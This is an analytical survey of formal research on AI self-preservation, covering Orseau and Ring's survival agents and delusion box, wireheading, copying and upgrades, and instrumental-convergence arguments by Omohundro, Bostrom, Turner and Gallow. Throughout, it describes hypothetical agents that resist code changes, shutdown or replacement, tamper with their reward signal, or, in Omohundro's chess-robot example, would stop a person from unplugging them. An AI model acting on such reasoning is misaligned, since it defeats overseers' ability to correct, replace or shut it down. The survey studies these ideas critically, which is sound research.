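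The programmers choose the initial state of a limited number of cells, perhaps a square, and the cells around them can start in any state. The utility is 1 as long as some critical part of the agent, which Orseau and Ring call its heart, keeps a certain pattern, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter from outside and destroy the heart. To avoid gliders, the agent may need to learn about its surroundings and react in sophisticated ways.

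How much intelligence an agent needs to survive depends on its heart and its surroundings. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes on an otherwise empty grid, since each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell has more than two. If that block were the heart and the rest of the grid were empty, the four cells alone would be an optimal agent.

Orseau and Ring allow the agent and its heart to drift away from their original cells, with the utility function following the agent. They also mention a utility function that counts the live cells in the whole grid, which is unrelated to keeping any particular agent alive.

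They describe the best initial program as the one that maximises the expected number of steps for which the heart survives. In their value equation, however, the weights of all steps add up to 1, so the program maximises the expected weighted share of steps the heart survives. The distinction matters when the agent might live for ever. Programs with a 1% and a 99% chance of doing so both have an infinite expected lifetime, but their weighted shares can differ.

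### Surviving to the end of time

Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, would compare those two programs directly by the 1% and the 99%. They use "liveness" scores, which rank actions by the probability of surviving to the end of time. This avoids fixing a horizon such as the survival agent's m, which they regard as arbitrary. The agent has a "repellor", a set of states it must never enter, instead of a goal to reach.

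In a game invented by John Conway, an angel's only goal is to survive. The angel stands on an infinite grid and can jump up to k squares each turn, after which a devil deletes one square. The angel wins if it never gets stuck. The devil can always trap an angel with k = 1, but an angel with k = 2 can escape forever, although this took 25 years to prove.

Their other example is an insurance company that receives a steady premium and pays claims at random times. It is ruined if its capital falls below 0. Let q be the expected claims per unit of time divided by the premium. If q is below 1, and the sizes of claims and the times between them follow exponential distributions, the chance that the company is ever ruined is

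q · exp(−(1 − q) · initial capital / average claim).

With an initial capital of 1, an average claim of 0.2, one claim every two units of time on average and a premium of 0.2, q is 1/2. The chance of ruin is 0.5 · exp(−2.5), or about 4%, so the liveness is 96%. If q is 1 or more, ruin is certain.

Zimmermann and colleagues also simulate a company over 302 months, once with its capital in cash and once in German shares. The company with cash does better at first but is ruined in month 273, while the one with shares survives to the end. Expected claims are twice the premiums, so a company that holds only cash has a liveness of 0. This single run shows that shares were enough for those 25 years, but not that they have a positive liveness.

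If every option carries at least a one-in-a-million risk of death at every step, the chance of surviving for ever is 0 for all of them. Liveness then gives the same score to an option with an expected lifetime of a million steps as to one with an expected lifetime of ten, which is a serious weakness in a guide to action.

Liveness can also favour desperate gambles. Suppose one action gives a 1% chance of living for ever and otherwise kills the agent at once, while another guarantees a billion steps and then death. Liveness favours the gamble. A survival agent with m = 100 values the gamble at 1.01 steps and the guaranteed life at 101, so it takes the guaranteed life. But it would value a guaranteed life of only 101 steps just as highly, because it ignores anything beyond its window.

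Zimmermann and colleagues don't propose that agents should do nothing but avoid repellors. They see negative goals as a complement to positive ones.

### What has to persist

Each of these agents needs a criterion for whether it still exists. The survival agent exists as long as its exact code does, and the agent in the cellular automaton exists as long as a pattern does. For Martin and colleagues, a universal agent exists as long as it keeps receiving percepts. These criteria give different answers about whether an agent survives fairly ordinary events.

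| What must persist | Beneficial upgrade | Copy on another machine, original deleted | Code missing for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact code | Death until the old code returns | Survival if the copy runs next | One step lost |
| A pattern | Survival if the pattern is intact | Depends on where the pattern has to be | Depends on whether the pattern may return |
| The stream of percepts | Survival | Survival if the copy's percepts extend the history | Survival if percepts keep arriving |

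#### A beneficial upgrade

The survival agent counts any lasting change to its code as a loss. It would refuse a patch that closed a security hole, and even a faster program that chose the same action after every history. But it might accept a temporary upgrade. Suppose there is a 50% chance that something will permanently delete the code right after the current step, and that running a patched version for one step would prevent this before the original returned. With m = 100, accepting the patch has value 100 and refusing it has value 51.

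Fully modifiable agents with other goals don't have this problem, because they judge new code by the utility it would bring. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of modifications and judges the future by the current utility function. The formula for V meets both conditions. The survival agent also meets them, which is why it rejects the upgrade.

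A real agent would also have to find out whether an upgrade is beneficial, which is hard without an infinitely fast device. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that approve a change to themselves only after proving that the change is beneficial. If the agent's methods of reasoning about its successors are too powerful, they become inconsistent, and the agent may approve obviously bad changes. If they are too weak, it can't approve obviously good ones.

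Requiring a pattern instead of the exact code allows more changes to the agent, but it protects only that pattern. An upgrade could replace everything else, including whatever makes the agent's decisions, and the utility would stay at 1. Requiring the exact code doesn't protect the survival agent's memories, because its utility doesn't depend on them. Orseau and Ring consider environments that alter an agent's memory, and such an environment could erase everything the survival agent had learned while leaving its code and utility unchanged.

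#### A copy

In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau (2014) tests how several agents respond to copying. The agents occupy slots, which stand for robot bodies or computers, and the environment can copy them to other slots or delete them. A slot-centred agent values only what happens in its own slot, while a copy-centred agent values the futures of all its copies equally.

When an agent can get a reward for letting the environment move it to another slot, the copy-centred agent accepts if moving gives more reward than staying, but the slot-centred agent stays as long as staying gives any reward.

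In a second test, the environment copies the agent and deletes the original one step later. The new copy receives a reward R and the original receives 0. If the agent stays instead, it receives R′ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the copy-centred agent values always copying at R/1.1 and always staying at 10 · R′, so it chooses copying only if R is more than 11 times R′. With a discount factor of 0.99, R must be more than 101 times R′.

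The same rule gives an odd result for a copy-centred agent that cares only about existing. If each step of existence is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, staying for ever is worth 10. If the agent copies itself once, both copies exist for one step and then one ends, which halves the value of the agent's future and gives a total of 1 + 0.9 · 10/2 = 5.5. The agent therefore refuses to copy itself, although one copy would live for ever. It would be indifferent if the environment moved it in a single step, without an overlap.

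In slides for a talk on this work, *The Multi-Slot Framework* (2014), Orseau suggests testing identity by offering a rational agent a reward for an action. Refusal would mean that something in the consequences does not preserve the agent's identity, and that the agent that gets the reward is not the one that acted. But refusal isn't such a clear sign, because the copy-centred agent regards the rewarded copy as itself and still turns down ten times the usual reward in the second test, with a discount factor of 0.9.

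Ordinary AIXI accepts both offers if, in its experience, they bring more reward than staying. It never expects to be the copy that gets deleted, because any history it can learn from belongs to a copy that survived.

Whether a pattern has survived depends on where it is required to be. If any heart on the grid counts, an agent can improve its chances of survival by scattering copies. But if the heart is as simple as the block of four cells, one may form by chance from debris after the agent is gone. Requiring the pattern to stay in its original cells is too strict for anything that moves. *Towards information based space-time patterns as a foundation for agent representation* argues that a definition of an agent in a dynamical system must allow for movement and for metabolism, through which living things replace their own material.

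#### A one-step interruption

The environment q_A tests what happens when an agent is interrupted. The survival agent loses one step of utility and then continues, so its death can be temporary. *Survival Strategies* (2008) requires non-survival to be permanent. Under that definition, the agent in q_A never died, but nobody could have known this during the step when its code was missing.

If a missing program belongs to the repellor, a liveness score gives the opposite result. Entering the repellor once counts as complete failure, just as an insurance company is ruined when its capital falls below 0, even if the next premium would have covered the debt. Under Martin and colleagues' definition, no death occurs in q_A, because a percept arrives at every step. This would be true even if q_A never restored the code.

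Ring and Orseau's more general idea of death, that an agent dies when it can no longer pursue its utility, handles the upgrade and the interruption better than any of the three criteria. An improved program can still pursue the utility, and an agent whose code is missing for one step loses that ability only for that step. But this idea can't define survival for an agent whose utility is survival. Such an agent would be alive as long as it could pursue staying alive, which is circular, so its designers have to name something concrete, such as a piece of code, that must stay the same.

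## When reward maximisers behave like survival agents

Ring and Orseau argue that a reward maximiser can behave exactly like the survival agent, which cares only about keeping its original code, even though the reward maximiser's utility function doesn't refer to its code. They first consider agents that can tamper with their inputs but cannot lose their code, and then let the environment rewrite the code as well.

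### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a delusion box. At each step, the agent's action includes a small program d, which the inner environment cannot read. The inner environment responds to the rest of the action with an observation, the box applies d to that observation, and the agent receives the result. If d changes nothing, the agent sees the inner environment as it is. If d replaces every reward with 1, the agent receives a reward of 1 whatever it does.

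The box stands for any short circuit a real agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares the box to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems with proofs. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure as necessary that the box exists. This assumption is restrictive because a Bayesian agent may stop exploring before it discovers the box.

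They compare four agents, which differ only in what they value and in which future steps count:

| Agent | What has utility | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward in each percept | The current step and the next m, equally |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a fixed goal, at most once, as judged from observations | All, but each step of delay halves the utility |
| Prediction-seeking | Each observation that matches the prediction | The current step and the next m, equally |
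| Knowledge-seeking | A history with a low prior probability | Only the step m steps ahead |

The candidate environments are deterministic programs, so each one either fits the history or doesn't. The prior probability of a history is the total weight of the programs that fit it. The knowledge-seeking agent therefore tries to rule out as much weight as it can.

### Who uses the box

Statement 1 says that the reward agent will use the box. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ its average reward without it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because it brings a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay the maximum reward at every step. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

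P > P · r̄ + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The comparison is as favourable as possible to abstaining, so the agent may switch much earlier. Suppose that trying the box for one step reveals whether it exists, that a failed attempt earns 0, and that the average reward is r̄ either way. With m = 100, the agent compares 101 · r̄ for never trying with P · 101 + (1 − P) · 100 · r̄ for one attempt. Trying is better if P is above r̄/(101 − 100 · r̄).

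| Average reward without the box | Use of the box is guaranteed above | A one-step trial pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 8.2% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 49.5% |

An agent that already does well has less to gain, so it needs to be more confident that the box exists.

The prediction held in a small simulation in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016). The agent could choose among 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four ways of reporting the reward. Rewards ranged from −3 to 3. The reward maximiser always chose a state with a reported reward of 3, whatever the true reward.

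According to Ring and Orseau, the Gödel machine wouldn't avoid the box either. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's design, this program rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and using the box is an improvement by the agent's own measure.

According to Statement 2, the goal-seeking agent will use the box too. It judges success from its observations, and the box can produce the right ones. Suppose the shortest successful sequence of observations has n steps, and reaching the goal in the inner environment takes l steps. Faking success is worth more than P/2ⁿ and the real route less than 1/2ˡ, so the agent uses the box by the time P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. If the real route takes ten steps and the fake one takes one, a probability of 1/512 is enough. If both take equally long, the threshold is 1, and the argument gives no reason to expect the agent to use the box.

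The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its world easy to predict (Statement 3). A good predictor makes at most about log₂(1/w) errors in an environment of prior weight w, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. The environments that contain a box together have more weight than the true one. If their total weight is 1/8 and the true environment has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent needs about three errors to be convinced there is a box, but up to 100 to learn how the inner environment works. Once more than half of the remaining weight is on environments with a box, the agent programs the box to output something predictable and never learns how the inner environment works.

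By Statement 4, the optimal knowledge-seeking agent, which knows the true environment, will not use the box consistently. Suppose eight environments with a box remain, each with prior weight 1/16. If the agent makes the box output only zeros, all eight remain possible and the probability of its history stays at 1/2. If it looks at the inner environment and each observation rules out half of the remaining environments, the probability falls to 1/4, 1/8 and then 1/16. The agent looks at the inner environment because it prefers histories with lower probability.

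This example also shows a gap in the argument. Only the probability m steps ahead counts, and three observations are enough to reach 1/16. With m = 100, the agent loses nothing by using the box now and looking later. The deadline moves one step later at every step, so this stays true and the agent could put off looking forever. The argument works only if every step spent on the box leaves something unlearned at the deadline, as in a world with more to discover than the agent can take in.

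### From rewards to survival

So far the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box. Statement 6 says that once the environment can also rewrite their code, the optimal reward agent is, under certain conditions, equivalent to the optimal survival agent. Both know the true environment, and there are two further conditions:

- The code can only be the original, c₀, or a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action in the inner environment, proposes itself as the next code, and sets the box to output 0. Its reward is therefore always 0.
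- The agent can alter its reward without losing information. Even its true reward remains visible elsewhere in the observation.

Ring and Orseau argue that the two agents have the same utility function because the reward is 1 exactly when the original code is running. The original code sets the box to 1, so the reward is 1. If the reward is below 1, the agent isn't acting optimally, so the code must be the simpleton.

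As stated, this is true only of histories in which the original code uses the box. An intact agent that leaves the box alone might receive 0.4, while the survival agent's utility would be 1. But the conclusion about behaviour can be proved without claiming that the utility functions are identical:

1. At each step, the reward is at most 1 if the original code is acting, and 0 if the simpleton is.
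2. The expected total reward is therefore at most the expected number of steps at which the original code acts.
3. If the original code always sets the box to 1, the two are equal.
4. Setting the box to 1 doesn't shorten the agent's life, since the inner environment cannot read the box's program, and it hides no information that the agent needs.

An optimal reward agent therefore uses the box at every step and chooses its other actions to keep its code running for as many steps as possible. The box makes every step alive equally good, so the agent can do better only by surviving for more steps.

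The equivalence concerns only how the two agents act on the inner environment, and even there they may break ties differently. Their behaviour can differ elsewhere, since the survival agent has little use for the box.

AIμ can become a survival maximiser without any box. If it receives a reward of 1 at every step until its percepts stop, its value equals S, the discounted share of time it can expect to spend alive. In the example with a 10% risk of death before each percept, its value and S were both 9/11.

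### A difference of one step

The paper defines the survival agent's utility at step t by the code cₜ, but the argument for Statement 6 uses cₜ₋₁. Code cₜ₋₁ chooses the action at step t, and the environment then returns cₜ, which chooses the next action. The reward at step t depends on cₜ₋₁ because it depends on which code set the box.

The reward agent therefore looks one step less ahead than the survival agent with the same m. With m = 100, the survival agent counts the 101 codes from cₜ to cₜ₊₁₀₀, while the reward agent counts the 101 codes from cₜ₋₁ to cₜ₊₉₉, the first of which is already settled.

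The two agents can disagree as a result. Suppose option A keeps the code intact until cₜ₊₉₉ and replaces it for certain at cₜ₊₁₀₀. Option B carries a 0.5% risk of immediate and permanent replacement but is otherwise safe. The reward agent values A at 101 and B at 100.5, so it chooses A. The survival agent values A at 100 and B at 100.495, so it chooses B.

The mismatch can easily be fixed by defining survival with cₜ₋₁ or by giving the survival agent a window one step shorter. With geometric discounting, the mismatch would not change the ranking of actions, because the reward agent's value would be 1 plus β times the survival agent's, where β is the discount factor.

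### The simpleton's reward

The simpleton's reward of 0 plays the same role as the implicit death-reward of AIXI. Suppose instead that the simpleton receives a fixed reward s at every step. The reward agent's utility is then 1 at steps when its original code acts and s at all others, which is the same as

s + (1 − s) · (1 if the original code acts, otherwise 0).

For any s below 1, this ranks actions exactly as the survival agent does. Even with s = 0.9, the agent minimises the expected number of steps lost, because nothing else can raise its total. The equivalence fails when s = 1, because the agent then receives the maximum whether or not its code survives, so it has no reason to protect itself.

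A reward maximiser could easily lose its reason to survive. In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent has to program the box again at every step. If the box kept its last setting, the reward of 1 would continue after the agent had lost its code. The agent would also have no reason to survive if rewards lay between −1 and 0, because the simpleton's reward of 0 would then be the best possible.

The simpleton comes from a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), where the environment can read the agent's code but not change it. Orseau and Ring use the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent a higher reward if it gives up every action except a default one, to test whether different agents would modify themselves to their own detriment.

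Suppose an agent without a box gets a reward of 0.6 per step, and the gambit offers 1 per step. Over 101 steps, refusing gives 60.6 and accepting gives 101, so the agent accepts and gives up its ability to choose. According to LessWrong, an agent that is wrong about the offer can end up with very little, because it can no longer act to improve its situation. If a false offer gives 0, accepting has the higher expected reward when the agent is more than 60% sure the offer is real.

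A safe agent with a delusion box already earns a reward of 1 per step, so it would gain nothing by accepting the gambit. If it has any doubt about the offer, it refuses.

A reward agent accepts or resists the same change to its code depending on the reward that follows. It protects its code, as a survival agent would, if the simpleton receives a reward of 0, but accepts the change if the simpleton receives 1 and there is no box. The survival agent refuses in both cases.

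### Relaxing the other conditions

The reward agent's resemblance to a survival agent depends heavily on the restriction to two programs. Suppose the environment could replace the agent with a third program that takes the same safe actions and also sets the box to 1. The reward agent would lose nothing and wouldn't resist, while the survival agent would count the replacement as death. The third program needn't be intelligent if the surroundings are harmless, but in a dangerous world the reward agent would want a replacement that could also fend off threats.

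The reward after a replacement might also vary from place to place. If one option carries a 2% risk of replacement by a program that earns 0.9 per step, and another carries a 1% risk of replacement by one that earns 0, the expected loss per step is 0.002 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The reward agent therefore chooses the first option, while the survival agent chooses the second because replacement is less likely.

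If the box hid the rest of the observation while it altered the reward, the agent would have to choose between collecting rewards and watching for threats. Suppose the agent gives up one step's reward each time it looks, and if it doesn't look, it has probability p of losing the other 100 steps in its window. The reward agent looks only if p is above 1%. The survival agent loses nothing by looking, so it looks whenever there is any danger.

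The box also has to deliver the highest possible reward. If it gave only 0.8 per step, while the inner environment gave 1 per step to any agent that first accepted a risk of immediate and permanent replacement, the reward agent would accept a risk of up to 20%, whereas the survival agent would accept none.

Statement 6 is about agents that know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that learning agents behave similarly and become identical to them in the limit, but don't prove it. Until a learning agent finds the box, it pursues ordinary rewards and may take deadly risks for them, as an agent uncertain of the danger does in the perilous environment. Whether it survives long enough to find the box depends on the environment.

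According to the paper's abstract, "under reasonable circumstances" the reward agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. The analysis above suggests a narrower claim, that the reward agent behaves this way if its own survival as a program is the only way to keep receiving the maximum reward.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge under threat

The goal-seeking agent resembles the survival agent less than the reward maximiser does. Its utility depends on observations, so to fake success it generally has to replace the observations it gets from the inner environment, which it may need to stay alive. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue the goal in the inner environment or to find a safe state and use the delusion box there. It could reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may prefer the box if pursuing the real goal is dangerous.

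Because the goal counts only once, however, the agent has no reason to survive after reaching it, whereas a survival agent always has a reason to continue. If one faked observation is enough to reach the goal, the agent needs to survive for only one more step.

For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau use a different simpleton, which passes on the inner environment's observations unchanged. The original code can feed itself predictable observations forever, while the simpleton exposes the predictor to a complex world and causes many errors. The agent therefore does best by keeping its code, much like the survival agent. But it has to look at the inner environment to avoid dangers, and each look risks a prediction error. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent will find the box very appealing.

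The resemblance also weakens over long periods. If the inner environment has a prior weight of 2 to the minus 100, the predictor makes at most about 100 errors before learning it. An agent whose code is replaced then loses nearly everything if m = 100, but only about 1% if m = 10,000. Even then, it would still prefer to keep its code.

According to Statement 7, the optimal knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent in this way. The argument uses a simpler, surprise-seeking agent, whose utility is 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If a modified agent sees only predictable zeros, it can never be surprised, so a surprise implies that the agent's code is intact. But an intact agent isn't always surprised, so survival is necessary but not sufficient for its utility.

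A surprise-seeking agent would leave a safe room in which nothing new ever happens. If 100 steps in the room would bring no surprises, and a dangerous region outside would bring 20 before the agent lost its code, it would go outside, while a survival agent would stay. Ring and Orseau still expect the threat of death to make a knowledge-seeking agent more timid, because it can learn nothing more once the environment has replaced its code.

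### The case for knowledge-seeking

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, Orseau explains that an agent can fake a reward but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own observations. He suspects that seeking knowledge is the only non-trivial goal that cannot be faked. A knowledge-seeking agent also faces no conflict between exploring and exploiting, because exploring is its whole task.

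In the same interview, Orseau admits that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In stochastic environments it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television for ever, which he says one could well call self-delusion. Each random bit rules out about half of the programs that fitted the history so far, so the agent values noise as much as a real discovery. Orseau reports that a later agent, which he designed with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter for all computable stochastic environments, doesn't have this defect.

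Behaving as intended is also a modest standard for an agent meant only to gather information. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't deceive itself about the world, but its utility function gives it no reason to care how its experiments affect it.

### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes instead to define utility over the agent's learned model of the world. In one of his two examples, a variable that the agent can observe directly keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one, and the agent earns 1 whenever it has predicted the value correctly. An agent that watches the variable averages 0.875, while one that blinds itself with the box averages 0.5, so the agent does not use the box. Hibbard concedes that the examples are not a general proof, and that designers must describe what they value in terms that match something in the learned model.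 He also proves that an agent won't change its own utility function, but he assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, so the proof does not cover the agents in Statement 6.

Everitt and Hutter give a simple formal version of the argument. If utility depends only on the state of the world and not on the setting of the box, then changing the setting can't raise utility directly. The condition is needed because a designer could define utility over states of the world and still choose the function "the reward as the box reports it". An agent with that utility would set the box to 1.

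## What the results show about self-preservation as a means to other goals

Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser protects its code because without the code it would lose a reward of 1 per step. Writers on AI risk often make a much broader claim, that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay in existence. If so, designers would have to expect self-preservation with almost any goal they chose.

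### The argument and its premises

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early and influential version of the argument. It calls self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the argument with a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it will try to stay plugged in. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it will look for a way to stop him permanently, since nothing in its utility function penalizes murder. It will also harden its body and store copies of its data in several places for the same reason.

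Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He points out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive. He also makes a more cautious claim, that across a wide range of goals and situations, an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist.

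Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent picks the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. The goal depends on what happens in the future.
3. The agent could do something for the goal if it continued to exist.
4. The goal would fare worse if the agent ceased to exist.
5. The agent foresees this, including how its actions affect its own existence.

An agent may have a reason to survive but stronger reasons to do something else. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow criticises Bostrom for inferring too quickly that an agent will pursue what would be useful to it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

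The first two premises are true of AIμ by definition, and the third is true whenever AIμ can still earn some reward. The results on death mostly concern the fourth premise, that the goal would be achieved less well without the agent.

An agent might have an excellent reason to survive and still destroy itself because it misjudges the consequences of its actions. AIμ knows its environment perfectly, but it accepts a power surge that will ruin its processor because its value formula assumes that it will keep choosing well afterward. A Bayesian agent that keeps surviving a danger comes to believe that the danger isn't there (Theorem 11).

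### What termination is worth

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on his paper, Omohundro (2009) says that actions which let the chess robot be turned off have "very, very low utility" for it. This is true of his robot because the number of games won can never fall, so a robot that plays no more games does as badly from then on as it possibly could, which is the situation in Theorem 7.

But if the robot's goal were to lose as few games as possible, being unplugged would be the best outcome, as in Theorem 8. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, whether being unplugged is bad for the robot depends on how well it plays. A robot that wins 60% of its games and loses the rest gains an average of 0.2 per game, so it has a reason to stay on, while one that wins 40% loses an average of 0.2 per game and would do better unplugged.

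In general, let V be the value of the best way of carrying on, D the value of termination and C the cost of preventing it. The agent prevents its termination if

V − C > D.

For a universal agent, D is 0 under the recursive value, any number the designer chooses under an explicit death-state, and the lowest possible reward under the ignorance reading.

If the goal concerns the state of the world, D depends on what would happen without the agent. Suppose a machine's goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It makes 100 a day, and its owners plan to replace it with a model that makes 120. The machine then has a reason to let them. Bostrom notes that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

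Omohundro expects that even agents with many copies will usually want to preserve themselves, because an agent is more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. For example, a new model might make 120 paperclips a day if it has the goal of making paperclips, and none otherwise. If the chance that it has this goal is only 80%, its expected output is 96 a day, which is less than the old machine makes, so the old machine has a reason to preserve itself. At 90%, the expected output is 108, which is more than the old machine makes, so the old machine should let itself be replaced.

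In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty, arguing that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and finds that neither supports the dangerous form of the argument.

### How many reward functions favour staying on

The claim that almost any goal favours survival is partly about how many goals do so. Theorems 7 and 8 don't address this, because they take the rewards as given. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study what is best under most reward functions, using a fixed list of states with a reward for each.

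*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's dissertation, explains the two key terms. Optimal policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions, and an action "seeks power" if it leads to states where the agent has more power. A state's power is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from it, on average across many possible reward functions.

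*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates one of the main theorems. If the futures open to the agent from state s contain a copy of those open from state s′, then s has at least as much power as s′ on most reward functions. "Most" here means that, whatever one believes about the rewards, at least as many ways of swapping the states around make s more powerful than s′ as make s′ more powerful than s.

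For example, suppose a machine can either switch off permanently or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. It maximises its long-run average reward, so only the reward of its final state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to "off" and the three rooms in 24 ways. A room gets the highest reward in 18 of them, so staying on is optimal in three quarters of the cases.

The reward for being off is one of the rewards that vary, whereas in the theory of universal agents it is always 0. The table shows how much this difference matters when each of the other rewards is equally likely to be any number in the range.

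| Range of rewards | Staying on is optimal if "off" is always worth 0 | Staying on is optimal if "off" gets a random reward like the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 75% |
| −1 to 1 | 87.5% | 75% |
| −1 to 0 | 0% | 75% |

In the middle row, "off" is better only if all three rooms have negative rewards, which has a probability of 1/8. The last column never changes, because the reward for being off shifts with the others, so the reversal that Martin and colleagues found can't occur in Turner's setting. However, Turner and colleagues show only a tendency, while Theorem 7 covers every non-negative reward function under which the agent still has something to gain.

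A designer can override the tendency by setting the reward for being off. With rewards between 0 and 1 and "off" fixed at 0.9, at least one room has a higher reward only 27% of the time. The tendency also depends on how the modeller divides up the states. If being unplugged, deleted and crushed were three separate final states, each with its own reward, one of them would have the highest reward half the time.

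### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow also studies randomly chosen goals, but these goals concern entire ways the world could go, whereas Turner and colleagues give a room the same reward however the machine got there. Gallow's imagined superintelligence, Sia, might want to calculate the digits of π and not want to interrupt the calculation, even to secure her survival. A universal agent's rewards can also depend on its whole history.

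Gallow assumes that each possible world is equally likely to satisfy Sia's desires well or badly, and that her desires about one world are independent of her desires about the others. With desires chosen at random in this way, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so in a single choice she is as likely to prefer allowing a shutdown as preventing it.

With three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance, because the values of many possible results tend to average out, while a single certain result can be extremely good. But Sia still chooses each option with a probability of at least 25% when there are three, and at least 12.5% when there are four.

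When one choice leads to others, Sia is also more likely to choose what gives her more choices later. Gallow points out that this is not a bias towards staying alive, although it sounds close to Turner's result. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if she survives, so the option that gives her more choices is the one that could kill her.

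A simplified version shows how this works. Let the desirability of each outcome be equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The safe option leads to one outcome. Russian roulette kills Sia with probability 1/6, and otherwise she picks the best of three further outcomes, which is worth 0.75 on average. Playing is then worth on average

1/6 · 0.5 + 5/6 · 0.75 = 0.71.

The safe outcome is equally likely to be worth any number from 0 to 1, so the probability that playing is better equals the average value of playing. Sia plays Russian roulette under about 71% of such desires, and under 62.5% even if death is always worth 0. If the safe option led to the same three outcomes as surviving the game, she would play only if death were the best of the four, which has a probability of 25%.

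An agent with a random goal favours survival to the extent that survival keeps more options open than the alternatives do. AIμ behaves similarly when it accepts an 80% risk of death for larger rewards.

Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it doesn't make human extinction the default result of building a superintelligence. This conclusion depends on allowing Sia to care how an outcome came about. If she cares only about the final state, as in Turner's example, the case for survival is stronger. Neither approach shows what a real system would do, because both assume that its goals are drawn at random, and nobody picks a system's goals that way. Gallow grants this assumption only for the sake of argument.

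### Keeping a goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both treat preserving one's goal and staying in existence as separate aims. An agent that changed its goal might survive forever without doing anything for its original goal. Bostrom considers preserving the goal more fundamental than survival, because software that can copy itself has less reason to care about any particular machine.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter test the argument on agents that can rewrite themselves. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also the utility function, or the policy, that it will use at the next step. The paper distinguishes three ways of calculating value:

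- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing the actions.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and takes into account that its modified self will choose the actions.

The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that the program now gets a utility of 0.6 per step, and that the modified program, with no reason to play well, would get 0.1 by the original utility function. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant utility of 1 per step adds up to 10.

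| Agent | Expected total if it keeps its goal | Expected total if it changes its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The realistic agent's 1.5 is the sum of 0.6 for the current move and 0.9 · 1 for all later moves. Each of the three agents would actually earn 1.5 after the change, measured by the original utility function.

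The ignorant agent makes the same mistake as AIμ when it accepts the power surge, so it may damage itself by accident.

Everitt and his co-authors leave open whether, after the change, the hedonistic agent will care only about surviving to enjoy its rewards or will not care whether anyone shuts it down. That depends on the value of termination. The agent will be indifferent to shutdown if being switched off still counts as a utility of 1, and will care only about survival if termination is worth 0.

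The paper proves that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later chooses to adopt will also act optimally by the original utility function (Theorem 16). The agent gives every possible percept a positive probability, so switching to a policy that would do worse after some percept would lower its expected total utility, and it would do better to keep its current policy. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

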